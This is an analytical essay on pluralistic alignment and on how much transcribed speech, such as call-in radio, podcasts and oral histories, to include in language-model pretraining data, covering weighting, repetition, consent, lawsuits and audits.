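An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it, even inconclusively, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A steerably pluralistic model can faithfully answer from a particular point of view when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population do.

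| Kind | Answer to "Should the county keep its hospital open?" | What the corpus should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The main arguments for keeping it, closing it or merging it with another | Good arguments for every position, whoever makes them |
| Steerable | What a local farmer would say, if the user asks for that | Enough text from every group the model may have to answer for |
| Distributional | "Keep it" in 60% of answers, if 60% of residents think so | Opinions in the same proportions as in the population |

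The last column is partly inference, because Sorensen and colleagues discuss pretraining data only for distributional pluralism. They expect a model to represent a population better when it trains on more data from that population. Counting each person equally fits distributional pluralism best, and setting a minimum for every group fits steerable pluralism. Overton pluralism needs the data to cover arguments rather than people, so 5,000 bloggers who all make the same point contribute less than one phone-in show on which callers disagree. A corpus chosen only for knowledge might do fairly well here, provided that people have written the arguments down somewhere.

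The link between corpus and answers comes from the way pretraining works. The training software penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Suppose that in 60% of the relevant texts the next word is "open" and in 40% it is "close", and that the model gives "open" a probability *q*:

*average penalty = −0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)*

The penalty is 0.67 when *q* is 60% and 0.98 when *q* is 90%. It is lowest at exactly 60%, so pretraining pushes the model towards the proportions of text, not people. If the host wants to close the hospital and the bloggers want to keep it open, the model will tend towards the 4 to 1 ratio unless the developer changes the weights.

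Training on people's ratings doesn't have this property. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% the other, a model that splits its answers 60/40 pleases the rater 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always gives the more popular answer pleases the rater 60% of the time. This fits the survey tests in which base models matched the public better than assistants did. Sorensen and colleagues found the same pattern.

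All three kinds of pluralism have drawbacks. A model that lists every position can make a fringe view look as well supported as the others. Steering can produce stereotypes, as it did when Anthropic's model answered as a Russian. A model that matches the population will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and it is unclear which population an assistant with users all over the world should match. Sorensen and colleagues add that a single model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions, since Overton and distributional pluralism can conflict.

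*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore asks developers to state which kind of pluralism they want and whose judgements define success. The judgements could be those of a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. It identifies a gap in research on Overton pluralism for small groups, in which a model sets out the range of views within one group. For a developer interested in speech, such a model might explain how older farmers disagree with one another about the hospital. To learn this, it would need more than one farmer's podcast, however long or eloquent the podcast was.

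### Whether to leave it to post-training

Many researchers try to make models pluralistic after pretraining, for good reasons. A corpus can have only one set of proportions, but one user may want a range of views and another may want to simulate a survey of Kenyans. Developers can repeat post-training far more cheaply than pretraining. They can also use survey data that includes each respondent's age and education, whereas they know almost nothing about the people who wrote the text on the web.

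Several methods already exist for making models represent different views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to give several perspectives in one answer, and reports that even a single small model can learn to do this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes Group Preference Optimization, which adapts a model to a group's preferences using little information about them. Another system, Modular Pluralism, combines a general model with smaller models for particular communities, and a further model summarises what they produce.

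Models also capture much information about opinions that they don't express by default. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was good at estimating the American public's answers, although nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its training data was balanced in any way. A model can learn from a single Pew report that most older people watch television news, without being trained on each person's views.

Nobody can steer a model to views it has barely seen. Suppose a poll finds that 70% of retired people in the county want to keep the hospital. Post-training can teach the model to give that answer 70% of the time when it speaks for retired people. But if their main reason is that the road to the next hospital floods every winter, and they have only mentioned it on the phone to a radio station, the model can't give that reason. It will probably supply a plausible one instead, such as the cost of travel,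 and a user couldn't tell that no retired person had said it.

This reply is strongest for groups with almost no text and much weaker for retired Americans, whose reasons probably appear in local newspapers, letters to officials and their children's posts. For most opinions in a large, well-documented country, the training data will contain the arguments many times, but the model won't have learned who makes them and how often. Post-training can teach it that. Tests in which researchers simply describe a person and ask the model to answer as them have given poor results, but they can't show whether the training data lacked the relevant text or the models failed to use it.

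Some of the later methods also need the missing text. A system like Modular Pluralism needs a model for each community, presumably trained on what its members have written or said. If they mostly talk, somebody has to record and transcribe them, just as for pretraining. A developer could also put transcripts of callers in the prompt when a user asks about the county. That would cost less than retraining, but somebody would still have to transcribe the calls.

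Developers can sensibly use the corpus to cover a wide range of views, and later stages to adjust how often the model expresses each one. Post-training can change how often a model gives an answer, usually with little data, but it is a poor time to teach the model hundreds of unfamiliar arguments and ways of speaking. Coverage matters even more when developers release a model's weights, because other people will add their own post-training and can't know what the original corpus left out.

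Researchers could test this division by training several base models on different amounts of one group's speech, giving them all the same post-training, and asking each to explain the group's views on subjects its members had discussed in the recordings. Members of the group would then judge the answers without knowing which model had produced them. If the model trained on none of their speech did as well as the others, developers could reasonably leave representation to post-training.

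### Speakers who don't want to be included

Some communities don't want developers to use their speech at all. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on web audio that included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* on behalf of Papa Reo, a language technology project run by the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media. Their main questions, quoted in Willison (2023), are where the developers got Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result.

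Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours of Māori audio, or 0.2% of the total. The world's roughly one million Māori are about 0.01% of its population, so they were heavily overrepresented by hours of audio. Critics of Whisper's use of Māori audio were not complaining that there was too little of it, and a representation ratio can't show whether anyone agreed to be in the data.

*Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an article about Te Hiku's radio station, explains that Indigenous communities are cautious because others have often used their knowledge and data without consent, payment or recognition. Te Hiku Media had spent three decades recording Māori speakers, many of them elders with dialects that few other recordings preserve, and it decided not to give the recordings to outside companies. McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty* quotes Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku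 Media as saying that colonisers had taken the language away and would now "turn around and sell it back to us".

 

Te Hiku built its own speech recognition software instead, and wrote a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) advises other communities to start a radio station but not to keep the recordings on free platforms such as YouTube or Facebook, where developers look for speech. An open licence doesn't settle whether developers should use a recording, because the person who uploaded it may not be the speaker, and a community may feel that no single member can give its language away.

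Refusing has drawbacks. Chandran reports that experts think the same technology can help preserve and revive Indigenous languages, and speakers of a language with little data can't use voice software that other people take for granted. Papa Reo offers an alternative, which is for communities to build the tools themselves. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes it as a seven-year, government-funded project to help smaller Indigenous communities make speech recognition and other AI tools while keeping control of their data.

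People may also want to stay out of training data for reasons that have nothing to do with language. Chasalow and Levy mention a 2019 workshop called "Please Don't Include Us", and point out that the pursuit of representative data can expose people to surveillance, especially those least able to resist it. A migrant who phones a community station about a bad employer has agreed to let that evening's listeners hear the call, but hasn't necessarily agreed to a permanent, searchable transcript of it.

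How much a refusal to share data matters depends on the target. If each public word counts equally, the developer can count only the words that people have allowed others to use, and the target stays the same. If every group must reach a minimum, a refusal can make the target impossible to meet. Suppose a community's station declines to share its 900 hours of speech, while 100 hours by other members are openly available. Using the 100 hours ten times would supply enough tokens, but those speakers would then represent the people who refused, and the two groups may well disagree about how far to trust outsiders.

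It would be more honest to leave the gap and report it. In principle, a community could also train and host its own model and let a developer's system consult it on agreed terms, much as Modular Pluralism consults its community models. The community could later withdraw its model, whereas it is very hard to remove a group's speech from a model already trained on it.

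## Choosing how much speech to include

After picking a target, such as equal weight for every person or a minimum for every group, a developer has to turn it into weights for the sources in the training mix. Pollsters face a similar problem when the people who answer a survey don't represent the population, so their methods are a good place to start.

### Weighting people and weighting sources

A pollster calculates a group's weight from two shares:

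*weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample*

If people without degrees are 60% of a county's adults but 40% of those who answer a poll, each respondent without a degree gets a weight of 1.5 and each graduate gets 0.67. If 70% of respondents without degrees and 50% of graduates want to keep the hospital, weighting raises the poll's estimate of support from 58% to 62%.

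To correct a poll for education, the pollster has to know which respondents have degrees. The respondents without degrees also have to think roughly like the people without degrees who didn't respond. Web corpora fail the first condition because their authors and speakers are mostly unknown. They probably fail the second too, since people who publish their opinions are unusual.

In practice, developers can weight only what they can label, usually a source or a format. Suppose transcripts make up 2.5% of a corpus and callers supply a tenth of the words in them. Quadrupling the transcripts' share raises callers' words from 0.25% to 1% of the corpus, but it also raises hosts' and guests' words from 2.25% to 9%, so the ratio between them stays at nine to one.

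Even with perfect labels, weighting works badly for groups that are rare in the sample. If a poll of 1,000 people includes only 10 members of a group that makes up 10% of the population, each of the 10 gets a weight of 10. If two of them change their minds, the group's result moves by 20 points and the whole poll's result moves by 2, as if 20 ordinary respondents had changed theirs. Pollsters often cap their weights for this reason and accept a slightly unbalanced sample.

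The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for how much precision weighting costs:

*effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights*

For the poll above it gives 550, so the weighted answers of 1,000 people are about as precise as the unweighted answers of 550.

We can apply the formula to a developer who repeats transcripts until they rise from 2.5% to 10% of a mix of fixed size. Transcripts get a weight of 10 ÷ 2.5 = 4, and everything else gets 90 ÷ 97.5 = 0.92. For every 1,000 tokens in the corpus:

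*sum of weights = 25 × 4 + 975 × 0.923 = 1,000*

*sum of squared weights = 25 × 4² + 975 × 0.923² = 1,231*

*effective sample size = 1,000² ÷ 1,231 = 812, or 81%*

The loss grows quickly with larger shares.

| Transcripts' share of the mix | Weight on transcripts | Weight on everything else | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 5% | 2 | 0.97 | 98% |
| 10% | 4 | 0.92 | 81% |
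| 20% | 8 | 0.82 | 44% |

This is only an analogy, because a language model doesn't calculate an average and neighbouring tokens aren't independent answers. The 81% also describes the whole corpus. The transcripts contain the same 25 tokens in every 1,000, and the same few people, however often they are repeated in training.

Kish's formula is more useful for counting speakers. If a phone-in show has one host who speaks 60,000 words and 200 callers who speak 150 words each, the effective number of speakers, weighted by word count, is 2.2. If speaker labels let the developer include only the callers' words four times, that number rises to 8.8, whereas including the whole show four times leaves it at 2.2.

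### How often a developer can repeat the same speech

A weight of 4 means that the model sees each transcript about four times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured what such repeats are worth by training models of up to 2 billion parameters on fresh and repeated text. They then tested how well the models predicted text they hadn't seen. A second pass over a corpus was worth 87% to 102% as much as the same amount of fresh text. Later passes were worth less, and repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after this many passes:

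*passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens ÷ parameters)^0.24*

That is four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. If the formula holds for larger models, a model with 7 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens could make about nine passes.

Repeating only part of a corpus raises prediction error less than repeating all of it. When half of the training text came from a subset that the model saw eight times, the error of a 45-million-parameter model rose by 0.032 to 0.034 bits per byte. A formula that Chai and Xiong fitted for partial repetition implies that the increase would be about 8% as large, or roughly 0.003 bits per byte, if a tenth of the training text came from a subset seen four times. That is close to the smallest difference they could measure, so raising transcripts from 2.5% to 10% of the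 training text by repetition should do little harm to prediction.

How a developer repeats text also matters. Showing the model each portion several times in a row raised the error by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the passes over the whole run. Concentrating the same number of repeats on fewer samples also raised the error, which is a reason to repeat many shows a few times rather than one show many times. Repeating code did more harm than repeating books. The study's seven sources included no collection of speech, and the researchers measured the model's prediction error, not its opinions.

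More passes over the same data eventually stop helping. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) describes an earlier law, from Muennighoff and colleagues, under which unlimited repetition helps no more than a fixed multiple of the original amount of distinct text would. The law is too optimistic for heavy repetition, since about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended up worse than a single pass over the same data.

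Small groups quickly reach these limits. Ten hours of a community's speech make about 120,000 tokens, which would have to be repeated more than 8,000 times to fill 0.1% of a trillion-token mix. The model would probably learn to reproduce them word for word. This would represent the community poorly and, worse, mistreat people who phoned a radio station about their own lives.

Developers usually choose a mix by running small trials, but these can mislead when the full run would repeat data and the trial doesn't. If 25 billion tokens of transcripts are available, a trillion-token run with 10% transcripts goes through them four times. A trial one-sixteenth as long needs only 6.25 billion tokens of transcripts and doesn't repeat any, so it makes a high share of speech look better than it would be in the full run. Developers can correct for this by limiting the trial to one-sixteenth of the transcripts,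 about 1.6 billion tokens, and going through those four times.

*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on mixes of web text with a small set of good Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, an ordinary short trial gave a share 85 percentage points away from the best one, while a trial with matched repetition was off by 10. For the smallest model, the matched trial did worse than the ordinary one, with an error of 55 points compared with 25. The paper defined the best mix as the one that trained a model to best predict other Wikipedia articles, so a developer adding speech to broaden a model's opinions would also need to judge the trials by surveys.

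### Finding new speech instead

New recordings bring in new speakers, which repetition can't do. For a corpus of a trillion tokens, getting from 2.5% to 10% with new speech takes:

*100 billion − 25 billion = 75 billion tokens*

*75 billion tokens × 0.75 words a token ÷ 9,000 words an hour = 6.3 million hours*

These transcripts would replace 75 billion tokens of other text. Adding speech without removing any other text would take 83 billion tokens of transcripts, or 6.9 million hours of speech.

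That is about 13 times as much audio as the Common Pile has from YouTube. People produce enough speech, since English-language podcasts would supply 75 billion tokens in about 17 months at the 2020 rate of 6.6 billion words in two months. Much less speech is openly licensed. The Common Pile and YODAS together have about a million hours of openly licensed video, some of it probably in both, and YODAS is in many languages.

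The case for new recordings is stronger for languages with little writing. *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026) considers Fongbe, spoken by about 2.2 million people, mainly in Benin, and Hausa, spoken by more than 80 million. In both languages, speech is far more plentiful than writing, so transcribed YouTube audio might supply text that doesn't otherwise exist. The main public set of transcribed Fongbe speech has only about 6 hours of people reading aloud. Two larger collections, of 31 and 61 hours, pair Fongbe audio with French translations, so their text would teach a model French rather than Fongbe.

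### What transcripts do to a model's abilities

Developers will also want to know whether adding more speech makes the model worse at other tasks. WebOrganizer tuned data mixes for two benchmarks, and those mixes contained almost no transcripts, which suggests that other formats help more with exam questions.

The most direct comparison comes from models that learn from pictures and text together. *2.5 Years in Class* (2025) describes a training set that combines frames, on-screen text and transcripts from 75,000 teaching videos. A language model tidied the transcripts, and using the raw ones instead lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 31.1 to 26.2. The paper attributes the drop to the short, incomplete sentences and filler words of speech, which were harder for the model to predict than ordinary web text.

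The model trained on raw transcripts did worse than the one trained on tidied transcripts, but it still beat the models trained on two collections of web pages with pictures, which scored 20.7 and 22.8. The result may not apply to text-only models or to talk shows, since lectures contain much of the knowledge that these benchmarks test.

Tidying transcripts seems to make a model more capable, but it can also change the opinion the speaker expressed. A reasonable compromise is to add punctuation and speakers' names, cut stutters and repeated words, and leave the rest of the wording unchanged.

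### Which speech to add

The choice of recordings matters at least as much as the amount. Each kind of recording adds different people and has its own skew. This table lists the differences, most of which are inferred.

| Source | Whom it mainly adds | New skew |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast archives | Presenters, reporters, politicians and the people they interview | Professional speakers, scripts and each station's editorial line |
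| Call-in radio | Members of the public, including some who never write online | Callers whom the staff choose, about two-thirds of them men, and a host who talks far more |
| Podcasts | Hosts, their guests and a great many preachers | Few distinct voices per hour, and audiences that are younger and better educated |
| Online video | Commentators, teachers and vloggers | Mostly men among news influencers, and institutions among openly licensed channels |
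| Oral history | Older people and communities that publish little | People whom an archive chose to interview, often recalling the past |
| Commissioned recordings | Anyone the developer can recruit | People with time to take part, answering the developer's questions |

Podcasts are the easiest kind of speech to collect in bulk. But they are among the least useful for filling the gaps that a text-heavy corpus probably has, because of who listens to them and because many of the hosts also write. Call-in radio is a better source of ordinary people's opinions, if the transcripts separate callers from hosts.

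Oral histories include people whom no broadcaster puts on air. However, a woman who told an interviewer in 1995 about her town in 1950 wasn't giving her views on today's politics. A developer should keep the recording date with the transcript so that the model can learn whose opinion it was and when they held it.

Commissioned recordings are the only source on the list that allows proper survey weighting, because the developer can ask speakers about their age and education, as well as for their consent. But they yield little text. If 5,000 people each talk for an hour, the result is 60 million tokens, or 0.006% of a trillion. Training on those tokens four times would raise the share to 0.024%, and if all four passes came in the last tenth of training, they would make up 0.24% of that tenth. VAANI, the Indian speech collection, shows that a project can recruit far more people, but also that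 it needs quotas to avoid having too many young speakers.

A developer could therefore use broadcasts and video for volume, and callers, oral histories and commissioned recordings for variety.

### Lawsuits over scraped video

YouTube is the obvious source of millions of hours of speech, and creators have sued several companies for taking videos from it. In the suit most relevant to transcripts, filed in August 2024, David Millette alleges that OpenAI secretly transcribed millions of YouTube videos to make training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Using YouTube Videos Without Creators’ Consent* (2024). A judge agreed to dismiss the state-law claims in March 2025, and the next month a federal panel sent the pretrial work in the suits against OpenAI to New York, according to Law360's *Millette v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. The case was still listed on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's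 *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) at the end of August 2026.

Newer suits mostly concern models that generate video. In April 2026, YouTube creators accused Amazon, OpenAI and Apple of bypassing the site's technical protections to scrape millions of videos for text-to-video products (Law360, *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI*, 2026). Apple replied that the videos had never been locked (Chawake, *Apple's defense in AI lawsuit*, 2026). It also argued that the creators had sued under the wrong part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (Law360, *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*).

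On 9 October 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the suit against Apple may proceed. According to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026), the models at issue turn text into video, so the ruling isn't about transcripts or language models. A week earlier, ByteDance failed to end another suit over video generation. The judge found it plausible that the company had got around at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports that Snap must face similar claims.

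At this stage judges decide only whether the allegations would make a valid case if they were true, so none of these companies has lost on the facts. But the creators object to how the companies obtained the videos, and that objection could also apply to a developer who downloads a video and keeps only the words.

Developers can reduce the legal risk by buying licences from broadcasters or using openly licensed channels. Both would probably add more professional and institutional speakers, so a cautious legal policy may make the speech in a corpus less like the public's. Developers who adopt such a policy should count this as a drawback.

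### Prompting the model to speak for a group

The cheapest alternative is to leave the training mix unchanged and prompt the finished model to answer as a member of a particular group. This needs no recordings or licences, and users can choose a different group for each question.

The results so far are weak. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested five post-trained models on 100 OpinionQA questions, using nine ways of describing eight groups defined by ethnicity and sex. They measured the distance between the models' answers and those of real Americans, so lower is better. Random answers scored 0.25. The best model, OLMo 2 7B, averaged 0.13, but the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random.

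Wording the description as an interview helped a little, lowering OLMo's distance from 0.14 to 0.12 with some ways of stating ethnicity and sex. The interview format and surnames also reduced stereotypes when the models described themselves as members of 15 groups. Without these measures, the models often used words such as "resilience" when playing Black characters, and some switched to Spanish when playing Hispanic characters, although the prompts were in English. Lutz and colleagues kept the answer options in one order, so some differences between models may come from a tendency to choose certain answer letters. They don't recommend replacing human respondents with models.

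In their 2026 tests, Jang et al. and da Silva et al. also told models whom to answer as, and their results were no more encouraging.

These failures don't show that adding speech would work better. Llama 3.3 70B was good at picking a group's most popular answer but evidently couldn't reproduce the disagreement within the group, since it put more than 99.9% of its probability on one option in 88% of cases. More transcripts in pretraining would probably not fix that, because the narrowing seems to come from post-training.

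A developer can use prompting to find out whether a model's problem lies in its post-training or its corpus. If the model estimates a group's opinions accurately but answers badly as a member of the group, the developer should work on post-training. If its estimates are also wrong, or members of the group don't recognise the reasons it gives, the corpus may lack their views and new recordings are worth trying.

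For a well-documented language such as English, a sensible first trial would be to raise transcripts to about 5% of the mix. Two passes over existing transcripts would be enough to reach that share and should barely worsen the model's predictions. The developer could then spend the money on a smaller number of new speakers from the groups whose views the model matches worst in survey tests. Going to 10% or more is hard to justify until someone shows that speech changes a model's opinions in the intended direction.

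### What an audit should report

Someone who audits a corpus for missing speech should report:

- the target, including the population that the corpus is supposed to represent;
- the share of tokens that began as speech, before and after filtering and in the final training mix, with the method of counting and its margin of error;
- the number of distinct speakers, the effective number after allowing for how much each one says, and the share of words from hosts and other professionals;
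- each group's representation ratio where the speakers are known, and the share of words whose speakers are unknown;
- word error rates for each group, and the share of its transcripts that the filters removed;
- the weight on each source and the number of times the model saw it;
- the source of the recordings, the licence or consent that covers them, and any communities that refused;
- each group's survey score before and after the change, with the spread of answers, the score for random answers and the result of simply prompting the unchanged model.
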